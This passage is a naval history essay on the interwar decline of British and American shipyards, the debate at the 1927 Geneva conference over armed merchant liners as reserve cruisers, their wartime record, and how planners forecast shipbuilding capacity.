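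The scheme made sense for the surviving firms because each could spread its overheads across more orders. Its effect on naval capacity is harder to judge. The yards it closed included William Beardmore's at Dalmuir on the Clyde and Palmers' at Jarrow on the Tyne, both of which had built battleships, as well as Earle's at Hull and Bow, McLachlan at Paisley. By the late 1930s the company had removed more than a million gross tons of annual building capacity.

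Yet Britain was short of labour rather than slips when it rearmed, so the closure of Palmers probably hurt the navy more through the loss of workers than through the loss of berths. The company had been Jarrow's main employer, and in October 1936 some 200 men marched from the town to London to ask for work.

### The men who left

Most British workers in the industry had compulsory unemployment insurance, so government insurance records show how the workforce changed. In 1924 the scheme covered roughly 250,000 people in shipbuilding and ship repair, and close to a third of them were out of work. Unemployment was still about a quarter in 1929, a fairly good year for merchant orders, and reached about 60 per cent in 1932, the worst year. By 1938 it had fallen to around a fifth, but the number of insured workers had dropped to about 175,000.

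That fall is roughly 2.5 per cent a year, much slower than in the invented example above. Yards still took on some apprentices, and in the slump a riveter in a shipbuilding town had few other jobs to go to. But the totals count a man who had not worked for four years the same as one in steady employment, and they don't separate labourers from the trades that mattered most to warships.

Some of those trades took years to learn, while jobs such as simple welding were easier to fill. Loftsmen drew the lines of a ship at full size on a wooden floor and made the templates from which others cut the steel, so their errors ran through the whole hull. Platers had to judge how a heavy plate would bend. Marine engine fitters aligned shafts and bearings to fine tolerances. Gun-mounting fitters were scarcer still, since a man could learn that work only where a firm was assembling a turret. An apprenticeship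 taught the basic trade, and men then learned warship work from older colleagues over one or two ships. If no ship came along for ten years, much of that warship knowledge was lost as the older men retired.

Men who left the yards had good reasons to stay away. Even in busy years a yard laid off each trade when its part of a hull was finished, and the work was outdoors, heavy and dangerous. Car and aircraft factories in the English Midlands and the south offered steadier jobs to men who could read a drawing and use a machine tool. Young men were the most likely to move, which left the yards with an older workforce. A man who had settled his family in Coventry would have taken a risk by returning to the Tyne for a battleship order that might not be followed by another.

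American yards lost many more people, although most of these had joined for the wartime emergency. Private yards employed nearly 390,000 wage earners in 1919, about 55,000 in 1929 and a little over 60,000 in 1937, after four years of new naval orders. The fall to 1929 is a poor measure of lost skill, because the emergency yards had hired and trained most of their workers within two or three years. The loss of experienced builders is a better one. *Ship Shaping* (Carroll, 2024) reports that only six of the 54 yards that started up to meet the demands of the war stayed active between the wars. Half of the yards founded before the war also closed or stopped building new ships, and some survived by making railway cars. A U.S. Naval Institute article on the aircraft carriers at Midway reports that the number of private yards able to build for the navy fell from thirteen at its wartime height to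 seven by the early 1930s.

### American orders from 1933

Naval repairs gave American private yards almost no help, because government yards did most of them. In 1932 some navy officers proposed new warships as unemployment relief, but President Herbert Hoover's administration refused. Carl Vinson, a Georgia congressman who chaired the House Naval Affairs Committee, put the idea to President-elect Franklin Roosevelt that December. Admiral Emory Land, the navy's Chief Constructor, feared that the private yards were at "starvation point" and that their expertise would disappear.

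They succeeded quickly. The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933, a law to revive the economy through public works and industrial codes, allowed public works money to pay for ships. Carroll reports that Roosevelt set aside $238 million for 32 warships the day after it passed, before the officials who would run the programme could object. A year later he added $40 million. In August 1933 the navy ordered the carriers Yorktown and Enterprise from Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia. Yorktown entered service in September 1937 and Enterprise in May 1938, both more than four years after they were ordered.

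The new money created around 20,000 jobs in shipbuilding districts. Harold Ickes, who ran the Public Works Administration, thought it a poor use of relief funds because shipbuilding needed a lot of capital and skilled labour, and his agency wanted to employ as many ordinary workers as it could. The navy was trying to solve a different problem, but Ickes's objection was fair given his agency's aim, since keeping experienced platers together was a costly way to employ the general public.

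The Vinson-Trammell Act of March 1934 gave the navy standing authority to build up to the treaty limits and to replace old ships, but Congress still had to vote the money each year. Opponents added provisions requiring half the warships to be built in government yards and capping private builders' profits at 10 per cent. Spending then rose as follows.

| Fiscal year | Regular funds | Emergency funds | Total |
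|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 43.0 | 28.5 | 71.5 |
| 1935 | 38.9 | 98.8 | 137.7 |
| 1936 | 78.9 | 108.0 | 186.9 |
| 1937 | 152.8 | 35.1 | 187.9 |

*Millions of dollars spent on replacing and expanding the fleet. Each fiscal year ended on 30 June. The figures come from Carroll, who notes that they leave out some naval construction.*

Emergency funds paid for 46 per cent of the four-year total. Regular funds barely changed in the first two years, so without the recovery programme the yards would have waited until about 1936 for a substantial increase.

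Members of Congress also influenced where the work went. South Carolina's two senators helped secure ships for Charleston Navy Yard, which the navy considered surplus and which was too small to build anything larger than a destroyer. The navy ordered a gunboat there that it had little use for. In January 1934 a California congressman, John McGrath, complained that a private yard near his district had received nothing. The yard got two destroyers in 1936. Carroll sees McGrath's influence in this, although the evidence is mainly the timing. He argues that spreading orders across yards made each ship more expensive, but won votes for a larger navy and kept yards open that could expand in a war.

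Shipbuilders also lobbied. A Senate committee under Gerald Nye found that the cartel of the three largest builders had coordinated its bids for cruisers in 1928, and that navy officials knew of this and even encouraged it because they cared more about preserving the yards than about the price. Builders were less eager for naval work when merchant orders improved. In 1935 and 1936, when the government tried to impose labour standards on its contractors, several refused to bid or made their bids conditional on an exemption. Two years later, New York Shipbuilding in Camden, New Jersey, had too few orders, and a senator warned Roosevelt that the yard, which had 5,300 workers, might close. The yard later won the contract for the first battleship of the South Dakota class.

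### The treaties or the slump

The timing suggests that the collapse of merchant shipbuilding, more than the treaties, caused the decline of most yards, although the building holiday and the closures happened in the same years. American merchant launches had already collapsed by 1925, after the wartime emergency programme ended. British launches fell from about 1.5 million gross tons in 1930 to about 130,000 in 1933, and shipyard unemployment peaked with that collapse. An extra battleship every eighteen months might have kept two or three large British yards busy, while the missing merchant ships had occupied dozens.

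The American record supports the claim even less. The U.S. Naval Institute article links the loss of yards to the fleet's shrinking from 774 ships in 1918 to 308 in 1931, and lists the treaties among the causes, along with isolationism and tight budgets. In 1933, however, the United States was still well below its treaty limits in many types of ship. It could lawfully have ordered cruisers, destroyers and submarines for years, but Congress and three presidents had chosen not to pay for enough of them.

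The treaties are more to blame for the decline in armour, heavy guns and mountings, which had no commercial customers. A merchant recovery could not have saved these trades, and the ban on new battleships removed nearly all their work for most of fifteen years. Even without the treaties, Britain might not have built much more. Navy General Board argues that the Treasury never intended to fund the four large ships that the Admiralty ordered in 1921, and that the orders were bargaining chips. Beatty's complaint about five lost years also predates the treaties. The holiday prolonged a halt that British ministers already wanted, and the 1930 extension carried it through the slump, when the armament firms' other customers had also stopped ordering.

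## Merchant fleets as a reserve of cruisers

A government that needed warships quickly could put guns and a naval crew on a liner already in service instead of waiting for berths, armour and turrets. The resulting armed merchant cruiser could patrol trade routes, escort convoys or stop enemy merchant ships, which freed regular cruisers for other work. The idea was decades old by the 1920s. According to Military Wiki's *Armed merchantman*, British and German yards were building civilian ships for wartime conversion in 1890, and in 1895 the German navy armed the liner Normannia with eight 6-inch guns for a fifteen-day trial.

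### Turning a liner into a cruiser

The first step was requisition, in which a government could take over a private ship in an emergency and compensate the owner. This took only days. The Admiralty's war plans of January 1939 called for fifty armed merchant cruisers, according to *Allied and Enemy War Plans and Dispositions*, a chapter of Stephen Roskill's official history of the war at sea. The Admiralty requisitioned one of them, Cheshire, a liner on the Liverpool to Rangoon route, on 29 August 1939, three days before Germany invaded Poland, according to the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island.

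The ship then went to a dockyard, where workers removed passenger fittings and surplus lifeboats, cut down the masts and rigging, and painted everything grey. They strengthened the deck under each gun, which was quicker if the builder had already stiffened the deck, as the Washington treaty allowed. They also turned part of a hold into a magazine and arranged a way to bring shells up to the guns.

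Guns were not the bottleneck component here, because Britain armed the converted ships from storage. It had saved hundreds of guns from the battleships and cruisers it scrapped, and the naval treaties did not limit old guns kept ashore. The same blog says that 629 of the 6-inch guns were in storage in 1939. The Naval Historical Society of Australia's *STUFT-Ships Taken Up From Trade* (1990) says that fifty conversions used nearly 300 of them, all made before 1918, and 100 anti-aircraft guns. At six guns a ship, the whole stock would have armed about a hundred liners if the Admiralty had had no other use for it.

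When the navy took over a merchant ship, much of the crew came with it. Engineers and stokers who knew the machinery could stay aboard under an agreement that placed them under naval discipline, while the navy supplied a captain and gunners. Lilley (2012) describes this arrangement in the Tenth Cruiser Squadron, which patrolled between Scotland, Iceland and Greenland from 1914 to 1917. Royal Navy officers commanded its ships, and naval reservists and merchant seamen manned them.

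The whole process of converting a liner usually took two or three months. In the First World War, the Admiralty decided on 17 November 1914 to replace the squadron's worn-out cruisers with liners, and requisitioned seventeen. One of them, Viknor, was already on patrol when it was lost on 13 January 1915, eight weeks after the decision, according to a British Naval Staff history. In the Second World War, the Admiralty commissioned all fifty of its planned ships before the end of 1939. Australia requisitioned the liner Westralia on 2 November 1939, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia's *Australian Naval History on 2 November 1939*, and commissioned it eleven weeks later.

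More extensive conversions took longer. Canada acquired three small liners in 1940 and rebuilt them, according to the Canadian War Museum's *HMCS Prince Robert Refitted as an Armed Merchant Cruiser*. The first entered service in July and the other two in December. Even so, a new cruiser would have taken two or three years to build.

Conversion could not remove the weaknesses of a liner's hull. It stood high out of the water, which made it an easy target, and it had no armour and fewer watertight compartments than a warship. The guns stood in the open along both sides, so only about half of them could fire at one enemy. A converted liner had only simple fire control, and a modern 8-inch gun could shoot about twice as far as its old 6-inch guns.

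### Two ideas of a cruiser at Geneva

In February 1927 President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four signatories of the Washington Naval Treaty to extend its limits to smaller warships. France and Italy declined, so only Britain, the United States and Japan negotiated at Geneva, from 20 June to 4 August. Hugh Gibson, a diplomat, and Admiral Hilary Jones led the American delegation. William Bridgeman, First Lord of the Admiralty, and Lord Cecil, a minister who strongly supported disarmament, led the British.

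The Americans wanted to apply the Washington ratio to total cruiser tonnage, and proposed 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. Britain would accept the ratio only for the largest cruisers, of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. It wanted all later cruisers limited to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns, with no ratio for these smaller ships. Japan mostly wanted to hold the fleets near their existing size. It also proposed to exempt surface ships of 20 knots or less with up to four guns between 3 and 6 inches, which would have left many lightly armed merchant ships uncounted.

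Geography explains much of this. Britain had bases around the world where small cruisers could refuel, whereas the United States had few in the Pacific and wanted ships with a longer range. Sir Austen Chamberlain, the British Foreign Secretary, disputed the need. According to Fanning, he told the American ambassador that a 7,500-ton cruiser could steam 7,000 to 8,000 miles at an economical speed. In a speech that November, Bridgeman argued that the British proposals would have saved taxpayers £50 million to £100 million within a few years, according to the press report *Geneva Conference*.

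Admiral Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at Jutland, explained why Britain wanted 70 cruisers. A battle fleet needed five for every three capital ships, so Britain's 15 capital ships needed 25. That left 45 to protect trade. About 12 of those would be refitting or refuelling at any time, leaving 33 to cover 80,000 miles of sea routes, about one for every 2,500 miles. Fanning points out that the same argument would have justified more than 70 cruisers, since no affordable number could have guarded such a distance.

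Seventy cruisers came to about 600,000 tons. According to Szudarek (2014), in *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)*, Britain had only about 380,000 tons built and building, so the larger figure surprised the Americans at the conference. On 5 July they replied that they would not consider a total above 400,000 tons, and they claimed the right to build 25 of the largest cruisers, which would use 250,000 tons of that total.

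### The liners in the argument

The American case against the 6-inch limit depended partly on merchant ships. A liner's deck could ordinarily bear the recoil of a 6-inch gun but not an 8-inch one. If most cruisers carried guns no larger than 6 inches, a fast liner could match their guns within a few weeks of going to war. The Springfield Republican, a Massachusetts newspaper, gave the numbers in an article that the Evening Post's *The Other Side* (1927) reprinted in New Zealand.

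| Speed of merchant ship | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| 20 knots or more | 42 | 4 |
| 15 to 19 knots | 300 | 50 |

The newspaper cited the battle of Coronel in 1914, in which two German armoured cruisers with 8-inch guns destroyed two British ships that were helpless once their few larger guns were out of action. An 8-inch cruiser could likewise sink an armed liner from beyond the range of the liner's guns. The Republican thought that the United States should keep such cruisers unless Britain offered something in return, such as a limit on arming its merchant ships.

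The U.S. Naval Institute's journal took up the point, writing that a 6-inch limit would "let in the entire British merchant marine". This was an exaggeration, since the Republican's own figures gave Britain only about 340 merchant ships that could make 15 knots. Just after the conference, Time reported that American officials had long worried about liners such as the Mauretania, which Britain could turn into fighting ships "by the mere mounting of guns".

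Jellicoe dismissed the use of armed liners as cruisers as "a landsman's idea". He described a big armed liner as an eggshell full of vulnerable machinery, with awkwardly placed guns fired by reservists. He thought the smallest cruiser could defeat any number of them. The British also said that the 8-inch gun would make equal tonnage unfair to them. They rated a large cruiser as superior to one with 6-inch guns by at least two and a half to one. Shell weight supports this figure, because the weight of similarly shaped shells rises with the cube of their diameter, and (8 ÷ 6)³ is about 2.4.

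Britain also saw its merchant fleet as something to defend. An unnamed spokesman for the British view told the New York Times that the United States could lose every cruiser and still carry on a war, whereas Britain would starve within weeks. The Evening Post's editorial writer noticed that both sides were talking about the same ships. The Americans counted as cruisers the fastest few dozen of the thousands of ships that the British saw as targets.

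How much an armed liner was worth therefore decided how serious the American complaint was. Let *w* be its value as a fraction of a regular light cruiser, and suppose that Britain and the United States had equal cruiser tonnage and armed every merchant ship of 20 knots or more. Britain's advantage would be:

*42w − 4w = 38w cruisers*

Britain would gain the equivalent of 38 cruisers if *w* were 1, more than half the seventy it wanted, but only about four if *w* were 0.1. The American argument implied a value near 1 and Jellicoe's a value near 0, and inspecting liners in peacetime could not determine the true value.

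### How much the liners contributed to the failure

The delegates came close to an agreement in mid-July. On 12 July junior members of the three delegations drafted a compromise that allowed Britain and the United States twelve large cruisers each and Japan eight. Later cruisers could not exceed 6,000 tons or carry guns above 6 inches. The Americans objected to both limits, and the Japanese thought the total tonnage too high.

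The British and Japanese delegations then agreed on 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers for Britain and 325,000 for Japan, with the same 6-inch rule until the end of 1936. The Americans rejected this too. According to Fanning, they objected to the smaller guns, the better ratio for Japan and the older ships that each power could keep above its total.

The British government was also divided. Bridgeman and Cecil were ready to accept equality with the United States in all cruisers, but most of the ministers who considered it in London would accept it only in large ones. On 15 July the government told its delegates that it could not admit by treaty "that parity of number means parity of strength". It meant that Britain had longer sea routes to guard, so an equal number of small cruisers would leave it weaker. The Americans had also complained that equal numbers would not mean equal strength,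 but because of liners. The Cabinet called the delegates home, considered allowing 8-inch guns on smaller cruisers, and decided against it. Cecil resigned after the conference broke up.

Historians give armed liners a small part in the failure of the talks. Szudarek calls the unresolved quarrel over cruiser parity the main cause, and adds that most British ministers would rather let the talks fail than accept the American demands. Fanning mentions armed merchantmen only in passing, when discussing a New York Times report that called the 6-inch proposal a trick to protect them. He blames the political leaders, arguing that Coolidge wanted an agreement but would not make concessions, and that the British Prime Minister, Stanley Baldwin, took little interest. He adds that both governments let their admirals set the terms.

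American shipbuilders also tried to influence the outcome. The three companies that dominated naval work hired a lobbyist, William Shearer, after calculating that limits on cruisers could cost them up to $54 million. He went to Geneva as a journalist and supplied reporters with anti-British material, but Fanning judges that he made little difference.

The London conference of 1930 gives a further reason to doubt that liners were decisive at Geneva in 1927. Japan asked that January whether the powers could limit the arming of merchant ships, and the Evening Post's *Armed Merchantmen* (1930) recalled that the Americans had attached "the greatest importance" to this at Geneva. Yet the United States signed the treaty in April without such a limit. It settled for separate totals for cruisers with heavier and lighter guns, and Britain reduced its claim from seventy cruisers to fifty. If liners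 had been the main obstacle in 1927, they should still have been an obstacle in 1930, when Britain had as many as before.

Later negotiators also found no way to limit them. In February 1936 an American delegate reported, in a telegram published by the U.S. State Department, that maritime states would be very reluctant to give up what they regarded as an ancient right to arm merchant ships. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, concludes that the breakdown of the whole treaty system showed the weakness of limits that were neither geographically nor technically comprehensive.

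### Parity and the merchant marine

While the delegates were still meeting, the American trade magazine Marine Review published *Naval Parity Is Impossible Without a Merchant Marine* (1927), which argued that equal navies would not be enough while one country had a much stronger merchant fleet. It complained that British cruiser demands were so large that the United States could match them only by building far more than it thought it needed, and said the American public would accept nothing less than parity in every class of warship. The U.S. Naval Institute's *American Naval Policy* (1928) made a similar case, calling the merchant fleet the first element of sea power and the navy the other.

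Shipping companies and shipbuilders stood to profit from this argument, but that doesn't make it wrong. Though the American merchant fleet was large, much of it consisted of slow cargo ships from the wartime emergency programme. It lacked fast liners, which private owners had little reason to build without help. In 1928 Congress voted more generous loans and mail payments for such ships. Japan went further in the 1930s, designing some naval auxiliaries and some subsidised liners so that they could be converted to aircraft carriers.

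The argument was strongest for supply, patrol and minesweeping ships. In the First World War the Royal Navy used far more merchant ships in these roles than it converted to cruisers, according to figures from the Naval Historical Society of Australia.

| British use of merchant ships, 1914–18 | Ships |
|---|---|
| Armed merchant cruisers | 69 |
| Anti-submarine escorts and decoy ships | 151 |
| Ships taken over as minesweepers | 84 |
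| Trawlers, drifters and yachts on patrol, January 1918 | 3,301 |
| Oil tankers for the fleet | 342 |
| Ships carrying food, ammunition and naval stores | 184 |
| Army transports | more than 360 |

Most of these jobs needed little conversion. A tanker carried oil for the navy much as it had for a company, and a trawler's winch could tow a minesweeping wire instead of a net. In the Second World War the navy requisitioned nearly 1,300 trawlers, drifters and yachts. It also converted three shallow-draught tankers, built for Lake Maracaibo in Venezuela, into the first ships designed to land tanks directly on a beach. Converted merchant ships made up about half of Britain's assault shipping between 1942 and 1945.

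The crews of these ships were also a reserve, and a government could not train experienced seamen quickly. Since 1859 the Royal Naval Reserve had enrolled merchant officers and seamen who trained with the navy and agreed to serve in war. Shortly before the First World War, the Admiralty added a section for trawler crews, because fishermen already knew how to handle heavy gear in bad weather.

However, a seaman could not serve in a warship and a cargo ship at the same time. In 1939 Britain had about 3,000 ocean-going cargo ships and tankers and 1,000 coasters, according to Roskill, and some 2,500 ships were at sea on an average day. They carried the country's food and fuel, so the navy could not draw freely on the ships or their crews. A count of the whole merchant fleet would therefore have greatly overstated how much of it Britain could spare for naval use.

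### Armed liners at war, 1939 to 1941

Britain and its dominions entered the Second World War with 58 cruisers instead of the 70 that the Admiralty had long wanted. The 50 armed merchant cruisers almost doubled the number of ships available for cruiser work, at least on paper. Half were to join the Northern Patrol and relieve its old cruisers, which watched the waters between Scotland, Iceland and Greenland for ships trading with Germany. The Americans had been right that liners would free regular warships for other duties. But most of the converted ships made only 15 to 18 knots, and the fastest liners generally became troopships.

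The Württembergische Landesbibliothek's *Royal Navy Hilfskreuzer* lists 57 passenger ships that the British and Commonwealth navies requisitioned as armed merchant cruisers, while Last Stand on Zombie Island gives 47 (41 British, three Australian and three Canadian). The reference site Navypedia counts fifteen lost between 1939 and 1941, but one of these was probably Hector, which Japanese carrier aircraft set on fire at Colombo in 1942. That would leave fourteen lost by the end of 1941, or about 25–30% of the force, depending on which total is right. The proportion was similar in the First World War, when 33 of 109 armed merchant cruisers and boarding vessels sank.

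Submarines sank ten of the fourteen. Liners on patrol were large, slow targets with little means of fighting back. But they were hard to sink, partly because some carried empty barrels in their holds to keep them afloat. U-boats needed five torpedoes to sink Forfar, six for Salopian and seven for Patroclus. Comorin was lost to an accidental fire.

Surface ships sank the other three. In November 1939 Rawalpindi, with old 6-inch guns, met the German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau near Iceland and scored one hit before they destroyed it. A year later Jervis Bay attacked the heavy warship Admiral Scheer to give its convoy time to scatter. Jervis Bay sank, but most of the convoy escaped.

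The third loss, Voltaire, is a better test of Jellicoe's view because the enemy was also a converted merchant ship. Thor, a German fruit carrier of under 4,000 gross tons with six 5.9-inch guns, fought three much larger British armed merchant cruisers in 1940 and 1941. It damaged Alcantara and Carnarvon Castle and sank Voltaire. Size and speed, the focus of the American figures, mattered less in these fights than good guns and fire control.

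Converted ships sometimes won. Smith recalls that in 1914 the British liner Carmania sank the German liner Cap Trafalgar off Brazil, although Carmania had the weaker armament. In November 1941 the German raider Kormoran, a former cargo ship, sank the Australian light cruiser Sydney but was also lost. Both ships had guns of about 6 inches. Kormoran had posed as a Dutch merchant ship until Sydney came within about a mile, so the battle began at a range where a cruiser's better fire control and armour helped least.

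Three days later the British cruiser Devonshire found another German raider, Atlantis, and sank it with 8-inch guns from beyond the range of the raider's guns. The two actions support the American argument that larger guns were the safest answer to an armed merchant ship. They give less support to the fear that liners could replace light cruisers in a fleet, because Kormoran won through disguise and surprise.

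A converted merchantman was nearly as useful as a cruiser against unarmed ships. Germany sent out nine as raiders, and they sank or captured more than 130 ships. Britain used its converted merchantmen mainly for blockade and escort, so the war gave no evidence of how much damage forty fast British liners might have done to American trade.

By 1941 the Admiralty had concluded that using such large ships as cruisers was a mistake. According to Navypedia, the Admiralty began converting them to troop transports that year and had largely finished by 1943. German submarine commanders had ranked troop transports above armed merchant cruisers as targets since the middle of 1940. A large liner could carry several thousand soldiers across an ocean, and Britain had far fewer other ways to do that than to put six old guns on a patrol line.

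## How naval planners estimated the time to expand building

The Admiralty knew from experience that converting a liner into a cruiser took two or three months. Forecasting how fast the yards could build new ships was much harder, and both Britain and the United States gave the job to peacetime committees. Britain's was the Principal Supply Officers Committee, which the Cabinet created in 1924 and reorganised in 1927. According to *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a Supply Board under the committee worked out what a hypothetical war would demand of industry and divided the country's factories among the navy, army and air force. The American equivalent was the Army and Navy Munitions Board of 1922.

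Planners could estimate the time needed to expand building by counting berths or workers, asking the makers of scarce parts what they could supply, or starting from what had happened in 1917 and 1918.

### Counting slips

The berth method began with a list of slips. Planners struck out those too short for the ships they wanted, then worked out how often each remaining slip could take a new hull:

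*Ships per year = suitable slips × 365 ÷ days each hull spends on the slip*

Planners multiplied the number of ships by the size of each to get the tonnage. They assumed for this calculation that every slip had enough men and steel and that a new keel was laid as soon as the previous hull was launched.

The Principal Supply Officers Committee surveyed British slips in 1930, 1934 and 1939. To avoid a repeat of the First World War, when urgent naval orders held back merchant building until the end of 1916, it divided the slips between the navy and merchant owners in advance. The surveys covered slips of at least 250 feet in active yards and left out boatyards and trawler berths. The committee kept a separate tally of closed yards that might reopen. *Factories and Plant* puts this reserve at 72 yards in 1930 and 18 in 1939, by which time many of the others had decayed too far to reopen within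 six months.

| Survey | Slips in naval yards | Slips in English merchant yards | Slips in Scottish merchant yards | Total | Merchant output expected in war (gross tons a year) | Expected tons per slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 168 | 127 | 164 | 459 | 1,600,000 | 3,490 |
| 1934 | 158 | 98 | 126 | 382 | 1,339,000 | 3,510 |
| 1939 | 134 | 75 | 57 | 266 | 1,200,000 | 4,510 |

*The last column divides expected merchant output by all slips, including those meant for the navy, so it is only a rough guide.*

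Expected output fell at the same rate as the number of slips between 1930 and 1934. Between 1934 and 1939 the number of slips fell by 30 per cent but the forecast by only 10 per cent, partly because in 1939 the planners halved the number of small warships they meant to build in merchant berths. The yards that had closed may also have been the least productive. Even so, the planners expected more output from each slip in 1939 than they had in the earlier forecasts.

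The final pre-war forecast was 1.2 million gross tons of merchant ships a year and 370,000 tons of warships. In 1941 the yards launched 1,156,000 and 364,000 tons, so both forecasts were within 4 per cent. They were this accurate partly because the government kept closely to the planned division of slips until 1942, even when the navy badly needed escorts. The forecast included no date for reaching these rates. In 1940, the first full year of war, the yards completed only about 800,000 tons of merchant ships, a third less than planned, because they could not find workers fast enough.

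### A calculation for Hog Island

Hog Island, the largest American emergency yard of the First World War, had 50 slipways near Philadelphia. According to Doerry and Koenig (2019), in *Industrial Mobilization in World War I*, it built 122 ships totalling 921,000 deadweight tons, a measure of the weight a ship can carry, and laid a keel every 5.5 days on average. At that pace each slipway received a new keel every 50 × 5.5 = 275 days. The berth formula then gives:

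*50 × 365 ÷ 275 = 66 ships a year*

The average ship was about 7,550 deadweight tons, so annual output comes to roughly 500,000 tons. A planner could have used the same 275-day figure to estimate the output of any similar yard.

The yard's actual average was much lower, at 41 ships a year. It finished a ship every nine days over the 1,082 days from laying the first keel on 12 February 1918 to completing the last ship on 29 January 1921. The formula overstates average output by about 60 per cent because it describes a yard at full production and leaves out the months of starting up and running down.

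Those first months mattered most in a war. The yard delivered its first ship, Quistconck, in December 1918, ten months after laying its first keel, twenty months after the United States declared war and one month after the Armistice. A planner who assumed a steady 500,000 tons a year from April 1917 would have expected about 800,000 tons by the Armistice.

Hog Island's building rate would also have been a misleading guide to an ordinary yard's, because Hog Island got many of its parts from outside factories and built almost only freighters of one standard design.

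### Counting workers

By the mid-1930s British planners had begun to doubt whether they should simply count berths. In 1936 the shipbuilding employers warned that labour would limit any expansion. A Shipbuilding Consultative Committee, chaired by the shipbuilder Sir Amos Ayre, then advised the planners. According to Johnman and Murphy's *The British Merchant Shipping Mission in the United States* (2002), the committee concluded in July 1937 that planners should count only berths "for which it is likely that there would be sufficient labour".

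Its members had an interest in this conclusion. They included Sir James Lithgow, whose company had been buying up surplus yards to close them, and a labour-based count made the 216 berths that the industry had given up look like a small loss. But the employment figures support them. About 139,000 people had work in shipbuilding and repair in 1937, when the yards were using about 65 per cent of their slips. If employment had to rise in proportion, filling every slip would have taken:

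*139,000 ÷ 0.65 = 214,000 workers*

The industry had 178,000 insured workers, including the unemployed, so even with all of them employed, the yards could have filled only about 83 per cent of the slips. This estimate is rough because the figures include repair workers and because a ton of warship takes more labour than a ton of cargo ship.

A more exact version counts man-hours, each being one person's work for an hour:

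*Ships per year = workers × hours each works in a year ÷ man-hours per ship*

The weak point is the last term, the labour needed per ton, which falls as a yard repeats a design and its workers learn the job. In June 1940 British yards had 28,800 people building new merchant ships, and they completed about 28 gross tons each that year. At that rate, the planned 1.2 million tons would have needed about 43,000 people. In 1941 about 36,000 people completed 1,156,000 tons, or 32 tons each. Part of the rise reflects ships begun in 1940, but a planner who assumed the 1940 rate would still have overestimated the number of workers needed.

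Planners also had to estimate how quickly firms could take on new workers. The best-documented British mistake in such estimates concerned aircraft. In spring 1938 manufacturers promised 12,000 aircraft in two years, based on rough guesses about how much labour they could absorb. In the first months they took on about 70 per cent fewer people than they had expected. A review that September found that the workforce would have to grow from just over 60,000 to more than 180,000 by January, but firms could not absorb more than 8 per cent a month. At that rate, trebling the workforce would take a little over fourteen months instead of four.

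The Air Ministry got round the limit by having the main firms pass at least 35 per cent of their outstanding orders to subcontractors, which already had workers. In the first half of 1939 the industry delivered 3,483 aircraft against a revised programme of 3,155. The first forecast had overestimated recruitment, and the revised one slightly underestimated the effect of subcontracting.

### Asking the makers of scarce parts

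The Admiralty had so few suppliers of armour, guns and mountings that it could compare its needs with the plant of each one. Planners worked backwards from the date a ship was due. A battleship's last turret had to be aboard about twelve months before completion, and the guns and mountings had to be ready some months before that. Planners added up the needs of all the ships on order to find the tonnage required each year, then compared it with what the firms could make.

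| Item | Capacity before expansion | Forecast need | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armour | About 3,500 tons a year in the 1920s, with subsidised plant for 18,000 more on the way | 22,000 tons in 1936, rising to 42,000 in 1939 | The first extensions proved too small, but late mountings then cut the demand |
| Gun mountings | Fully employed by 5,325 tons in 1936 | Well over 11,000 tons by 1939 | Deliveries were at least three months late by early 1938 |
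| Fire-control gear | Four firms in 1936 | Far more than four firms could make | Twenty-eight firms were at work by 1939, but shortages continued |

*Figures from Early Replacement, 1934-1938.*

At the end of 1918 five British firms could make up to 60,000 tons of armour a year, so planners could see how far the industry had since shrunk. The Admiralty had long expected armour to be the bottleneck. It paid to extend the plant in 1936, and again in 1938 because the first extensions were too small. It also ordered more than 12,500 tons from Czechoslovakia, of which 10,000 had arrived when war broke out. By 1939 the shortage had eased, because ships waiting for gun mountings could not yet use their armour, and the Admiralty estimated that the enlarged plant could make about 62,000 tons a year in wartime.

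From the survey of mountings, planners saw in 1936 that the need would more than double in three years, and the Admiralty paid for new plant. But the main shortage was skilled labour, which extra machines did not relieve. The Admiralty eventually had to reschedule its entire programme to match the supply of mountings.

The number of firms making fire-control equipment was too optimistic a guide to supply. The firms' total capacity grew ninefold between 1936 and 1939, but by mid-1939 planners expected to receive only about 35 per cent of the main items that cruisers and battleships needed to aim at aircraft, and about 10 per cent of some items for destroyers and sloops.

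All these figures also depended on what the government would allow. When ministers agreed to speed up the naval programme in 1936, they ruled out emergency control of labour and any great disturbance of ordinary trade, so estimates made on those terms assumed a peacetime economy. *Early Replacement* argues that ministers would have swept aside the limits on industry if war had seemed closer, as they did from the end of 1938. Chancellors of the Exchequer also found the estimates useful for opposing naval requests on the ground that the yards were full. A foreign government that read the same figures might therefore have underestimated how fast Britain could expand once it stopped protecting civilian business.

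### Projecting from the last war

The years 1917 and 1918 gave planners their only recent record of yards expanding at full speed. Doerry and Koenig quote figures showing that in 1917, before it entered the war, the United States had 42 yards with 154 slipways for steel ships. By 1919 it had 72 yards and three times as many slipways, 461 in all. But output of both warships and merchant ships peaked only after the fighting had ended. Slipway counts also could not have predicted that quarrels among the merchant programme's leaders would delay it by about four months in 1917.

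This record was a poor guide to what the next war would require. A planner relying on it could reasonably have allowed two years to triple the number of slipways and a little longer to get the ships. *Industrial Mobilization and Material Procurement*, a chapter of an American naval history, compares the two wars.

| US Navy spending | First World War | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| All naval spending | about $3.5 billion | about $100 billion |
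| Building and equipping ships | $0.7 billion | $22 billion |

Spending on ships was about thirty times as high in the Second World War as in the First, and higher prices account for little of the difference. The navy also ordered whole categories of equipment for which experience from the earlier war was almost no guide. It acquired nearly $2.5 billion worth of electronic equipment and some 82,000 landing craft, although it had carried out no amphibious operations in the First World War.

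British planners made a similar mistake about merchant shipping. In 1937 and 1938 they assumed that annual losses would match the average of the First World War and that the yards could build a million gross tons of dry-cargo ships a year. They therefore concluded that Britain had enough shipping for the first year of a war. Johnman and Murphy quote a later historian who called the assessment "almost entirely hypothetical". By the end of 1939 officials were already describing the excess of demand over supply as "fantastic".

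Losses rose sharply after Germany occupied France and gained the use of its Atlantic ports. Between June and October 1940 the Allies lost about two million gross tons, a rate of nearly five million a year. Planners had not allowed for the fall of France, so a more accurate count of slips would not have corrected their estimates.

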